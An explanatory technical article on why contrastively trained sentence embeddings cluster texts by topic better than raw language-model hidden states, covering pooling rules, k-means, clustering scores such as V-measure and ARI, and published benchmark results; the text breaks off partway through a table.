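# Why contrastively trained sentence embeddings cluster by topic while raw language model hidden states often do not

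## Two ways to turn a text into a vector, and how differently they cluster

A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a program computes from a text so that it can be compared with other texts by arithmetic. Researchers can take the internal numbers that a language model produces while it processes the text, or they can use an embedding model, a network trained to give related texts similar vectors. Both kinds of vector hold several hundred or several thousand numbers, and they often come from nearly the same network. Yet when a clustering algorithm groups texts without labels, the groups built from an embedding model's vectors usually match the texts' topics much better. Topic here means what a text is about, not how someone wrote it or where it appeared.

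### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 such pieces for the Google model of the same name. Each token starts out as a vector that depends on which token it is and where it stands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention adds a weighted mix of information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network adds a further change. In the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, slightly simplified, the vector for token n after layer l is

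x(n, l) = x(n, l − 1) + a(n, l) + f(n, l),

where a is the output of attention and f the output of the feed-forward network. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 1,200 hidden states. Clustering needs one vector per text, and some rule has to reduce the many to one. Such a rule goes by the name of pooling, and the simplest choice is to average the hidden states of the last layer. Hidden states from a language model that has had no training as an embedding model are raw states for short.

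The information in raw hidden states depends on the model's training task. GPT models learn to predict the next token from the final-layer hidden state at each position, and their attention cannot reach later tokens. BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and the model learns to recover the originals from the words on both sides. BERT also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. This second task trains the hidden state of a special symbol at the front of the input. That state looks like a ready-made vector for the whole text, but Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that it is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training.

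Neither prediction task directly rewards similar vectors for texts on the same topic. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two unfinished sentences, one about a company merger and one about a surgical patient, that both have "done" as a likely next word. Their final hidden states have to support much the same prediction, so they may lie close together even though the topics differ. This argument from the training objective has a limit, because a model predicts the later words of a medical text better if its hidden states encode that the text is medical. We should therefore expect hidden states to contain some information about topic.

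### Embedding models

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) makes the practical case for a separate kind of model that gives each sentence its own vector. BERT scores the similarity of two sentences well when it processes them together, but a collection of 10,000 sentences has 49,995,000 pairs, and processing them all took about 65 hours on a GPU of the time. Computing one vector per sentence required only 10,000 runs, which took about five seconds, and comparing the vectors took about a hundredth of a second more. This speed makes it practical to search a large archive by meaning, find duplicate questions or cluster documents.

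People had already tried averaging BERT's output to get sentence vectors. Reimers and Gurevych compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs and found an average rank correlation of 54.81 (out of 100). Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 61.32. Their own model, a version of BERT trained further on labelled sentence pairs, scored 74.89. Most embedding models since have used a contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls paired texts together and pushes other texts apart.

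### Distance and k-means

Two measures of closeness recur in this field. The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the vectors coordinate by coordinate, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, computed as their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If one first scales every vector to length 1, the two measures carry the same information, because then

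‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

and ranking pairs by one gives the same order as ranking them by the other.

The usual clustering algorithm, k-means, works with squared Euclidean distance. The user fixes the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Place k centres, for instance on k of the texts.
2. Assign every text to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the texts assigned to it.
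4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no text changes cluster.

K-means is meant to minimise the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the sum of every text's squared distance to the centre of its cluster. Steps 2 and 3 never increase this sum, so the procedure eventually stops, but the resulting grouping may not be the best one, so people run it several times. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026), which groups a language model's vocabulary this way, uses typical settings. It scales the vectors to length 1, runs k-means ten times from different starting centres, and keeps the run with the lowest sum.

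### The size of the gap

In *MTEB*, Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) compared 33 models on a common set of tests, including 11 clustering datasets. Clustering was scored by V-measure, which is high when each cluster contains mostly one label and each label falls mostly in one cluster. On a scale of 0 to 100, averaged BERT hidden states scored 30.12 and the embedding model MPNet scored 43.69. MPNet scored higher on all 11 datasets, by 8 to 28 points.

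Those two figures are old, and the gap between them reflects both contrastive training and a different pretrained network, because the MPNet embedding model was not built from BERT. Zhang and colleagues provide a newer comparison within a single network, Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B, on Twenty Newsgroups, a collection of posts from twenty internet discussion groups. Raw states scored between 5 and 14, depending on which layers and tokens were averaged. After contrastive training on about a million examples, the same network scored 40. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dedicated embedding model that Alibaba built from the same family, scored 63. Size alone evidently does not close the gap, since BERT, with little more than a hundredth of the parameters, scored 23 on this collection in MTEB, higher than Qwen-3 8B's raw states.

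Still, the gap is one of degree, because raw states can form clean clusters without further training, at least with BERT. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged BERT's last-layer states for each sentence and fitted five clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, a relative of k-means that allows partial membership. They then labelled each cluster by its most common source. The label matched the true source for 85.74% of the sentences, and for 87.66% with the number of dimensions reduced. GPT-2, a next-token model, reached only 37.82% without the reduction and 70.30% with it.

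But the five sources differ in nearly everything, including style. Subtitles are short, spoken and full of questions, while legislation is none of these, so grouping the texts by style would score about as well as grouping them by subject. Aharoni and Goldberg call such a source a domain, and note that the word is loose, since "medical text" can cover both research papers and conversations between doctors and patients.

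### Four texts

Suppose, for example, that a model turns four texts into vectors of three numbers each: a medical abstract, a medical chat, a law abstract and a law chat.

| Text | Topic | Style | Shared offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstract | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Medical chat | 1 | −3 | 20 |
| Law abstract | −1 | 3 | 20 |
| Law chat | −1 | −3 | 20 |

Real hidden states have no coordinate reserved for topic. Such a property usually corresponds to a direction that spans many coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same. The Euclidean distance is 2 between the two abstracts and 6 between the two medical texts. Subtracting one vector from another cancels the offset, so the offset doesn't affect these distances, but it has a large effect on cosine similarity. All six pairs have a similarity above 0.95, including the medical abstract and the law chat, which share neither topic nor style.

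K-means is designed to minimise the within-cluster sum of squares, and with two clusters, splitting these texts by style gives by far the smallest sum. If the abstracts form one cluster and the chats the other, the centres are (0, 3, 20) and (0, −3, 20), every text is at squared distance 1 from its centre, and the sum is 4. If medicine forms one cluster and law the other, the centres are (1, 0, 20) and (−1, 0, 20), every text is at squared distance 9, and the sum is 36. Separating one text from the other three gives about 26.7, and pairing each text with the one that differs in both topic and style gives 40.

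K-means can still get stuck in the topic grouping, since each text in it is already nearest to its own centre. How often this happens depends on the starting centres. The common k-means++ method picks one text at random as the first centre, then picks the second with probability proportional to its squared distance from the first. If the first is the medical abstract, the weights are 4 for the law abstract, 36 for the medical chat and 40 for the law chat. Only the law abstract leads to the topic grouping, and its probability is 4/80, or 5%. With ten runs and the lowest sum kept, the result is practically always the style grouping.

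A classifier that uses only the sign of the topic coordinate sorts all four texts correctly, and would do so even if the style values were 300 and −300. The labels used to train the classifier identify which coordinate matters. Plain k-means has only distances to use, and each coordinate contributes to the average squared distance in proportion to its variance. For two texts drawn at random from a collection, with repeats allowed, that average is exactly twice the sum of the coordinates' variances. Here topic has a variance of 1 and style a variance of 9, so style accounts for 90% of the average squared distance. If further training stretched the topic values to 3 and −3 and shrank the style values to 1 and −1, topic would account for 90% instead, and k-means would group by topic, while the classifier's accuracy would stay the same.

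Information can thus be present in a set of vectors even when the distances between them mostly reflect something else. Researchers test for its presence with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the fixed vectors, and compare the probe's accuracy with a clustering score to see whether the information also shapes the distances. *Are Classes Clusters?* (Varekamp, 2021) made a comparison of this kind on product reviews and news headlines. For Sentence-BERT vectors, a classifier reached an average F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) of 0.53, while k-means with each cluster labelled by its most common class reached 0.22. For plain weighted word counts, the figures were 0.55 and 0.07. Word counts were therefore marginally better for classification but far worse for clustering. This was a small course project, and a classifier that has seen labels should beat an algorithm that has not,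 so the gap between 0.53 and 0.22 proves little by itself. The change in ranking between the two representations is harder to explain away. It also shows that training as an embedding model narrows the gap between what a classifier can recover and what clustering finds, but doesn't close it.

The cleanest measurement comes from microscope images. In *K-CLUE*, Vieira, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tried to separate stained from unstained cell nuclei using vectors from seven pretrained image networks. A linear probe could detect staining almost perfectly from all seven (above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance). Yet the F1 of k-means varied by 44 points across networks, and it was good only where staining lay along the directions of greatest variance. When they rescaled the main directions to equal variance, the spread fell to one point. Whether a nucleus is stained is a yes-or-no matter of colour,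 far simpler than the topic of a newsgroup post, so rescaling may not work as completely on text.

The share of variance a feature explains is a poor guide even to whether a network uses it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It learned both perfectly. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, and in a plot of the directions with the most variance, the points clustered by the easy feature alone. In the earlier paper that the experiments come from, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the hard feature became steadily more difficult to see as easy features were added, and with four of them it was barely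 detectable in the plot unless you knew where to look.

When raw states fail to cluster by topic, the cause can lie at several steps between the text and the clustering score. The labels may reflect a text's source more than its subject, or the score may be low even for a reasonable grouping. The chosen layer may carry topic only weakly, and averaging over tokens may dilute it. A large shared offset or a few directions of very high variance may also dominate the distances and obscure topic. Contrastive training changes those distances, depending on which texts it treats as pairs, and topic-modelling software adds its own processing before it displays any clusters.

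## Choosing the labels, the texts and the score

K-means groups the four-text example by style, and whether that counts as a success depends on the labels. The grouping matches the labels "abstract" and "chat" perfectly, but it is useless for separating "medicine" from "law" because each cluster holds one text on each subject. Published scores also vary with the test. Averaged last-layer states from the smaller BERT score 87.66 out of 100 in one well-known test and 30.12 in another, although the vectors are computed the same way. The two tests differ in their labels, texts, clustering algorithm and scoring formula.

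### Four clustering scores

Suppose an algorithm sorts 20 texts, ten on medicine and ten on law, into two clusters.

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 8 | 2 |
| Cluster B | 2 | 8 |

Purity is the easiest score to compute. It is the share of texts whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. Here that is 16 of 20, or 0.80. Purity can't fall below 0.5 with two equally common labels, or below 0.2 with five. It also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and would be 1 if each of the 20 texts had its own cluster.

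V-measure uses entropy, the average number of bits of information needed to identify something. Write C for the labels and K for the clusters. H(C) is the uncertainty about a text's label before you know anything about the text, and H(C|K) is the uncertainty left once you know its cluster. H(K) and H(K|C) are the same quantities with the roles exchanged. Then

homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C),

completeness = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K),

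V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness).

With two equally common labels, H(C) is 1 bit. Inside either cluster the labels split 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so homogeneity is 0.28. The table is symmetric, so completeness and V are also 0.28.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of texts. The 20 texts form 190 pairs, of which 90 share a label, 90 share a cluster and 58 share both. If someone dealt the texts at random into two clusters of ten, the expected number sharing both would be 90 × 90 / 190, or about 42.6. The index measures how far the real count rises above that expectation, as a fraction of the greatest possible rise:

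ARI = (58 − 42.6) / (90 − 42.6) = 0.32.

The general formula replaces the 90 in the denominator with the average of the number of pairs that share a label and the number that share a cluster. Random groupings score 0 on average, and a grouping that matches the labels perfectly scores 1.

The same grouping therefore scores 0.80, 0.28 or 0.32 depending on the measure, so comparing a purity from one paper with a V-measure from another is badly misleading. V-measure, unlike the ARI, is also not corrected for chance. If each of the 20 texts gets its own cluster, homogeneity is 1, completeness is 0.23 and V is 0.38, which is higher than the V of the sensible grouping in the table. The ARI of these 20 clusters is 0.

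A fourth score, the silhouette, needs no labels. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its cluster and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. The text's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the overall score is the average over texts. In the four-text example, the style grouping scores 0.68 and the topic grouping scores −0.31. A high silhouette is evidence that the groups are compact and well separated, but people still have to read the texts or use labels to find out what the texts in each group have in common.

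### Five coarse domains

The score of 87.66 comes from Aharoni and Goldberg, who clustered 10,000 sentences drawn equally from subtitles, medical documents, EU law, the Koran and software manuals. They tested the smaller BERT and six other pretrained networks, and fitted Gaussian mixtures with 5, 10 and 15 clusters. They clustered both the full vectors and the first 50 components from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They scored the clusters by purity, which allows several clusters to take the same label. Some of their results, in per cent, were as follows.

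| Vectors | PCA, k = 5 | PCA, k = 10 | PCA, k = 15 | No PCA, k = 5 | No PCA, k = 10 | No PCA, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 53.65 | 68.14 | 73.44 | 45.93 | 65.80 | 76.26 |
| BERT-base | 87.66 | 88.02 | 88.37 | 85.74 | 85.08 | 86.37 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.61 | 89.04 | 89.94 | 69.88 | 81.07 | 85.91 |
| GPT-2 | 70.30 | 84.76 | 82.56 | 37.82 | 39.02 | 41.45 |
| XLNet | 55.72 | 68.17 | 72.65 | 30.36 | 32.96 | 48.55 |

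RoBERTa, like BERT, is trained to fill in masked words, while XLNet, like GPT-2, is trained to predict words one after another. One baseline was word2vec, which, like GloVe, gives each word one fixed vector. Another was latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which infers topics from the words that occur together. LDA scored only 24.31 with five clusters, barely above the minimum possible score of 20. Aharoni and Goldberg point out that LDA was trained on only these 10,000 sentences, while the other models had been pretrained on large collections. They also list 15.08 for random assignment. That score is impossible for purity as they define it, since the most common of five labels makes up at least a fifth of any cluster, so they must have computed this baseline in some other way.

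They also published the full counts for one BERT grouping with five clusters. Its purity is 87.5%, and the same counts give a V-measure of 72.6 (out of 100) and an ARI of 0.72. BERT's V-measure on MTEB, the benchmark of Muennighoff and colleagues, is 30.12, more than 40 points lower, although the two tests used nearly identical vectors.

A good part of that gap comes from the labels, which mark domains. Texts from one domain usually share a style as well as a subject. Subtitles are the clearest case, with 1,918 of the 2,000 sentences landing in one cluster. Films and television series cover too many subjects for a shared topic to explain this, but their subtitles do share the short, spoken style of dialogue.

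The 1,249 misplaced sentences support the same conclusion. They averaged 11.62 tokens, against 20.5 for the whole collection, and more than three quarters of them fell into the software or subtitle clusters. Of the 597 misplaced sentences in the software cluster, 340 contained numbers, including a medical line made up only of percentages. Of the 372 in the subtitle cluster, 61% contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. "What is Avonex?" comes from a medical document and asks about a drug, but it was placed in the subtitle cluster, presumably because it is a short question.

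Other misplaced sentences landed in the cluster that matched their subject. A heading about viruses in an EU legal text landed in the medical cluster, and a line of film dialogue about the International Criminal Court landed in the legal one. Aharoni and Goldberg argue from such cases that a text's source is too crude a definition of its domain. All these sentences count as errors when purity is calculated, including those that a person sorting by topic would have put in the same cluster.

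### Did PCA improve GPT-2's geometry?

GPT-2 gained more than 30 points from PCA with five clusters and more than 40 with ten or fifteen. PCA may have repaired a distorted shape in GPT-2's vectors, but the clustering method could also explain the gains. Aharoni and Goldberg used mixtures with full covariance matrices, so the algorithm had to estimate the width and tilt of each cluster in every direction. In 768 dimensions, the size of BERT-base's vectors, that takes 295,296 numbers per cluster, estimated from about 2,000 sentences. In 50 dimensions it takes 1,275.

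PCA is also unlikely to repair the distances. It keeps the directions of highest variance, so any direction that dominated the distances before will dominate them at least as much afterwards. (Whitening is different because it equalises the directions.) This suggests that PCA mainly made the mixture easier to fit. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because BERT-base had the same number of parameters to fit and lost only two points without PCA. Something about GPT-2's states made the fit much harder, and Aharoni and Goldberg take the contrast as a sign that the two kinds of model encode the information very differently. Running k-means on the GPT-2 vectors with and without PCA would help to separate the explanations, since k-means estimates only the centres. Until someone runs that comparison, 37.82 is poor evidence about the distances between GPT-2's raw states.

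### Finer labels and the choice of k

MTEB is a much harder test. For each clustering dataset, Muennighoff and colleagues compute one vector per text and run mini-batch k-means, a fast variant that updates the cluster centres from 32 texts at a time. They set k to the number of different labels and score the result by V-measure. The texts come from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv), the discussion site Reddit, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and Twenty Newsgroups.

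The labels come from the sources themselves. Reddit labels are the names of subreddits, the site's forums, and each run on titles alone mixes between 10 and 50 of them. Stack Exchange titles are labeled by site, with labels drawn from 121 sites, such as the one for mathematics. arXiv papers have labels at two levels, main fields and their branches, which the benchmark uses in three ways. Some runs use only main fields, such as mathematics and physics. Some take papers from a single field and use its branches, such as algebraic geometry and numerical analysis. The rest mix branches from all fields, so the vectors have to separate physics from mathematics and probability from topology at the same time.

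Style helps much less here than it did with subtitles and legislation. Two abstracts in neighbouring branches of mathematics have the same format, a similar tone and a large shared vocabulary, so clustering has to rely mostly on their subject. The texts are also often short. Newsgroup titles average 32 characters, and Reddit titles about 65. On arXiv, adding the abstract to the title raised BERT's score from 27.51 to 35.19 with the same kind of label. But on Stack Exchange, BERT scored 43.58 on titles and 26.55 on titles with the full post. The extra text is very unlikely to have caused such a drop. The labels for the longer posts may be finer than whole sites, since the example that Muennighoff and colleagues print is "unity", the name of a game engine.

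Even ideal vectors would score below 100 on such labels, because the categories overlap. A preprint on arXiv can belong to several categories, and the benchmark keeps only the first. One of its Reddit examples, titled "Headaches after working out?", comes from a forum on ADHD but would have suited a fitness forum as well. Suppose there are 20 equally large forums and one post in five is in a forum other than the one its subject suggests, chosen at random. An algorithm that recovered every post's true subject would then get a V-measure of 64.

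The choice of k can also change the score when the vectors stay the same. If each text in the four-text example stands for 25 nearly identical ones, k-means with k = 2 groups the 100 texts by style, giving a purity of 0.5 and a V-measure of 0 against topic labels. With k = 4, it finds medical abstracts, medical chats, law abstracts and law chats, and purity rises to 1, V-measure to 0.67 and ARI to 0.49. Topic is the second-largest difference between the texts, after style, so k-means separates the topics only when it has more than two clusters. A similar effect may explain why GPT-2's score rises from 70.30 with five clusters to 84.76 with ten, if some of the domains split by format before they separate from one another. MTEB sets k to the number of labels, which penalises vectors in which topic comes second. That is reasonable if the user wants topics, but a low score doesn't show that topic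 plays no part in the distances.

### Cleaner labels

Using better labels is one way to check how much the labels matter. *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English* (Silcock and Dell, 2023) introduces a dataset with such labels, HEADLINES, built from local American newspapers of 1920 to 1989. These newspapers reprinted news agency articles but wrote their own headlines, so one article could appear under dozens of headlines. Silcock and Dell scanned front pages, used an embedding model to find reprints of the same article, and treated all headlines for one article as a cluster. HEADLINES has 34.9 million headlines in about 6 million clusters. The labels are not perfect, but the reprint detector reached an ARI of 91.5 (out of 100) on a hand-labelled sample.

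Silcock and Dell then ran MTEB's clustering test on samples from it. The best model, ST5-XXL, a large embedding model built from Google's T5, averaged about 78, compared with 43.71 on MTEB's own datasets. They attribute the difference, at least in part, to cleaner labels, because two headlines in a cluster summarise the same article, while two posts in a subreddit may have little to do with each other. They add that supplying the true number of clusters, k, makes the task easier than most real ones, where that number is unknown.

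Cleaner labels probably do help, but a V-measure of 78 on HEADLINES can't be compared directly with a score on Twenty Newsgroups. The average cluster in HEADLINES has fewer than six headlines, and small clusters raise the V-measure even when the grouping is random. Randomly assigning 6,000 headlines, six for each of 1,000 articles, to 1,000 groups of six gives a V-measure of about 74. If the samples that Silcock and Dell tested had clusters of roughly that size, random assignment would score most of the 78 points. In a typical Twenty Newsgroups run in MTEB, with 20 labels and about 6,000 titles, it would score only about 1 point. ARI, which corrects for chance, would have been a fairer basis for comparison.

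The labels also mark individual news stories, which are narrower than topics. Two headlines about different strikes in the same week share a topic but belong to different clusters, so vectors that grouped all labour news together without separating the stories would score badly. A model can be good at grouping headlines by story and mediocre at grouping them by topic, or the reverse.

### How far shared words go

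Texts on one topic tend to use the same words, so some clustering by topic is possible without a neural network. To measure how much, *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared five commercial embedding models with four simple similarity measures on MTEB's 11 clustering datasets. One of these measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of tokens two texts share by the number of distinct tokens in both combined. Another, BM25, is a search engine formula that gives more weight to rare words and corrects for text length.

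| Similarity measure | V-measure (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio (matching characters) | 0.140 |
| ROUGE (shared words and word pairs) | 0.190 |
| Jaccard | 0.191 |
| BM25 | 0.209 |
| Lowest embedding model (gemini-embedding-001) | 0.387 |
| Highest embedding model (text-embedding-3-small) | 0.483 |

Word overlap thus achieves 40 to 55% of an embedding model's score, depending on the model. It misses links between texts that share a subject but few words, and such pairs must be very common among titles of 30 to 100 characters.

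These scores can't be compared directly with MTEB's, even though both use the same datasets and formula, because Goel and colleagues replaced k-means with complete-linkage clustering. This method starts with every text in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their two most dissimilar members, so one odd text can block an otherwise sensible merger. They needed such a method because Jaccard similarity gives a number for each pair of texts but no vectors for k-means to average. We therefore can't conclude from BERT's 30.12 on MTEB that its raw states beat word overlap by nine points.

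### Controls for a fair comparison

Researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the vectors only if they hold the rest of the test constant. Both sets of vectors should come from the same texts, cut off at the same length, and be scored against the same labels. The value of k should also be the same, preferably with a few larger values tested as well, since these can reveal topic structure beneath a stronger division by style. The clustering algorithm and any preprocessing should match too. On Aharoni and Goldberg's sentences, GPT-2 scored well below word2vec or well above it depending on whether PCA was applied.

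Clustering algorithms start from random positions, so one run per model is too few. Aharoni and Goldberg report a spread of 6.13 for BERT-large and 7.14 for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, over five runs with PCA and five clusters. The average scores of these two models and BERT-base are within four points of each other, so their order at that setting could easily be due to chance. A score for randomly shuffled labels is easy to add and would expose the problem with small clusters.

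The last control is to run the same clustering algorithm on vectors built from word counts. Averaged word vectors, which ignore word order and context, serve a similar purpose, and Muennighoff and colleagues included them in MTEB. GloVe vectors had a mean score of 27.73 over the 11 datasets, only 2.4 points below BERT's raw states. On Twenty Newsgroups, GloVe scored higher than BERT, 25.83 to 23.35.

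## Choosing the layer and reducing many token vectors to one

For the same network, texts and labels, changing which layers and tokens are used and how they are pooled can change the clustering score by more than 20 points. In a GPT-style model, the last token's state in the last layer clusters poorly because of the task the model was trained on, even though it is the only state in that layer that can draw on the whole text.

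### Why the last token's state is a poor summary

A next-token model has a learned vector v(w) for every token w in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final hidden state h with each of these vectors and converts the products into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(h · v(w)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(h · v(u)) over all tokens u. Taking logarithms gives

log p(w) = h · v(w) − log Z.

Since Z is the same for every w, the product of the state with a token's vector is that token's log probability, up to a constant. Two texts that give every token exactly the same probability must therefore have the same final state, whatever they are about. (This assumes that the vocabulary vectors differ from one another in every direction, which is nearly certain with over 100,000 vectors in a few thousand dimensions.)

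Zhang and colleagues show that the next-token prediction objective has the same form as a contrastive loss. Training pulls each state towards the vector of the token that came next and pushes it away from the vectors of all other tokens. Raw states are therefore already the product of a kind of contrastive training, one that pairs each text with its next token rather than with a related text.

This simplified example reuses the merger sentence and the surgery sentence, each cut off just before "done", and adds a third text, "To pay for the merger, the company issued new". Each state has only two numbers, and the vocabulary has four tokens, with the vectors (3, 0) for "done", (2.5, 0) for "complete", (0, 2) for "shares" and (0, −2) for "scalpel".

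| Text | State | done | complete | shares | scalpel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger: "… the deal was" | (2, 0.5) | 72.7% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Surgery: "… the procedure was" | (2, −0.5) | 72.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Merger: "… issued new" | (0, 3) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

The merger sentence is at distance 1 from the surgery sentence and 3.2 from the other merger sentence, so k-means with two clusters would group it with the surgery sentence. The second number still encodes the topic, since it is positive in both merger texts and negative in the surgical one, but it affects only the probabilities of unlikely words. "Shares" is about seven times as likely after the first text as after the second, but this hardly matters for predicting "done", so training does little to increase the difference.

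### Three pooling rules

GPT-style models use causal attention, so the state of token n can draw only on tokens 1 to n. In "The bank raised its interest rate", the state for "bank" is the same as it would be in "The bank of the river", because the words that distinguish the two meanings come later. In a 100-token text, the tenth token can influence 91 of the states in a layer, while the ninetieth can influence only 11. In BERT, which attends in both directions, every token can influence all 100.

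Write x(n) for the state of token n in the chosen layer and N for the number of tokens. The common rules are

last token: e = x(N),

mean: e = (1/N) × Σ x(n),

position-weighted mean: e = Σ w(n) x(n), with w(n) = n / (1 + 2 + … + N).

In a text of four tokens, the position weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

Last-token pooling uses a state with full context, while mean pooling reduces whatever varies from token to token. The four-text example can show this with an added next-word coordinate, which is 10 or −10 at random for each token while topic and style stay constant through a text. In the last-token vectors, this coordinate has a variance of 100, and topic accounts for less than 1% of the total. Averaging over 100 tokens cuts that variance to 1 and raises topic's share to 9%. The reduction is smaller in real text because tokens are not independent. Style still accounts for 82% of the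 variance, and averaging cannot remove it because it is present in every token, as topic is. The position-weighted mean keeps most of the benefit of averaging and gives more weight to the states with more context.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, built a test on which both mean pooling and last-token pooling fail. They used GPT-4 to write two-part queries, each paired with one similar and one dissimilar two-part text. The dissimilar text differed from the query only in the first part or only in the second. A pooling rule passed if its vectors placed the query closer to the similar text. With states from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a next-token model tuned to follow instructions, mean pooling handled early differences but did badly on late ones, because the early tokens have the same states in both texts and dilute the rest. Last-token pooling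 tended to miss the early differences. On the mixed set, neither rule did better than chance.

### Mean and last-token pooling on clustering tests

Real clustering data favour the mean, at least with small models. Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings*, tested last-layer states from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, on 21 English clustering datasets from MTEB. Mean pooling scored 45.8% and last-token pooling 33.2%. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 39.8% and 28.9%. (These figures are not comparable with BERT's 30.12 on MTEB's original 11 datasets, because the newer collection includes some much easier ones.)

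Appending a special end-of-text token and using its state lowered the scores to 23.4% and 22.8%. This may be because the model is trained to predict the next token, and in training data the text after such a marker often belongs to an unrelated document, so the topic of the preceding text does little to help the prediction.

If the last token's state mostly encodes the next word, one can try to make the next word a topic. Roth and colleagues wrapped each text in various prompts, with these results for Llama-3.2-1B, in per cent:

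| Input | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| This sentence: "…" belongs to the following cluster: | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| This sentence: "…" means in one word: | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| This sentence: "…" can be summarized as: | 43.9 | 36.7 |
| Cluster the text: "…" | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| Which cluster would you assign the sentence: "…" to? | 43.4 | 30.8 |

The best prompt added 13.6 points to last-token pooling without any change to the network. The position of the instruction explains the results better than Roth and colleagues' suggestion that commands work better than questions, since "Cluster the text" is a command and did not help. After "belongs to the following cluster:" the likely next word is the name of a group, whereas an instruction placed before the text barely changes what the model predicts at the last token. A prompt can also end with a question mark, but the answer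 may then begin with "I", "The" or a new line rather than the name of a group.

Mean pooling gained almost nothing from any prompt. Most of the tokens it averages come before the instruction ends, and the prompt's own tokens are the same for every text.

The effect also depends on the model. The cluster prompt raised the last-token pooling score by less than two points for Qwen3-0.6B, but by 18 points for Qwen3-4B and 17 for Qwen3-8B. Roth and colleagues attribute the small model's result to its lower capacity, which fits these figures. Greater size did not improve plain mean pooling, where Qwen3-8B scored 35.3%, below the 0.6B model.

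They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a contrastive loss, keeping the cluster prompt. The best version scored 53.9% with last-token pooling and 52.7% with mean pooling. Performance typically peaked after about 100 training steps, or 12,000 examples, and a run took under half an hour on one GPU. Compared with using the prompt alone, fine-tuning added about 7 points for each pooling method, and the large difference between the methods was gone. Changes in attention on a few test sentences offer a plausible explanation. In "a man is driving a car", the last token's attention moved away from the words of the prompt and towards "man", "driving" and "car".

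### Better vectors without training

Prompting for one word is the best known of several methods that leave the network unchanged. Another is to repeat the input. Springer and colleagues use the prompt "Rewrite the following paragraph: S. The rewritten paragraph: S" and average the states over only the second copy of S. Every token in that copy can draw on the whole first copy, so even the states of early tokens can reflect what comes later in the text. On their two-part test, this worked whether the texts differed early or late.

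Repetition raised Mistral's average over all 56 MTEB datasets from 42.38 to 48.64 and added nearly 17 points on sentence similarity, but the score on the 11 clustering datasets fell slightly, from 34.14 to 33.80. Perhaps later context matters more for working out who did what to whom than for identifying a topic, which is often clear from a few words.

The one-word prompt scored even lower on clustering, at 27.53. But it had the best classification score of the methods that needed no training, 73.84 compared with 64.87 for plain mean pooling. MTEB's classification test trains a classifier on the vectors, so this is another case where training with labels can recover information that the distances between vectors do not reflect.

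A more direct remedy is to remove the causal restriction so that every token can attend to the whole text. Springer and colleagues tried this without further training on 28 MTEB datasets of all kinds. Mistral-7B's average score rose from 49.03 to 58.24, but Llama-2-7B's fell from 47.27 to 43.03. Such drops are one reason conversion methods such as LLM2Vec retrain the network afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues propose using a different set of vectors altogether. In each layer, attention computes a value vector for every token,

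v(n, l) = W × x̂(n, l − 1),

where x̂ is the hidden state from the layer below, rescaled to a standard size, and W is a learned matrix. Attention then passes weighted sums of these value vectors on to later tokens. An earlier token also affects the weights in these sums, but the content that later tokens receive from it comes from its value vectors. Zhang and colleagues argue that value vectors should therefore capture what a text contributes to everything that follows, and not only to the next word. A probe supports half of this: it predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately from hidden states than from averaged value vectors.

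The method averages the value vectors over all tokens and a set of layers. The scores below are averages over three MTEB clustering datasets: bioRxiv titles, medRxiv titles and Twenty Newsgroups.

| Vector | Llama-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, last layer | 16.5 | 14.5 |
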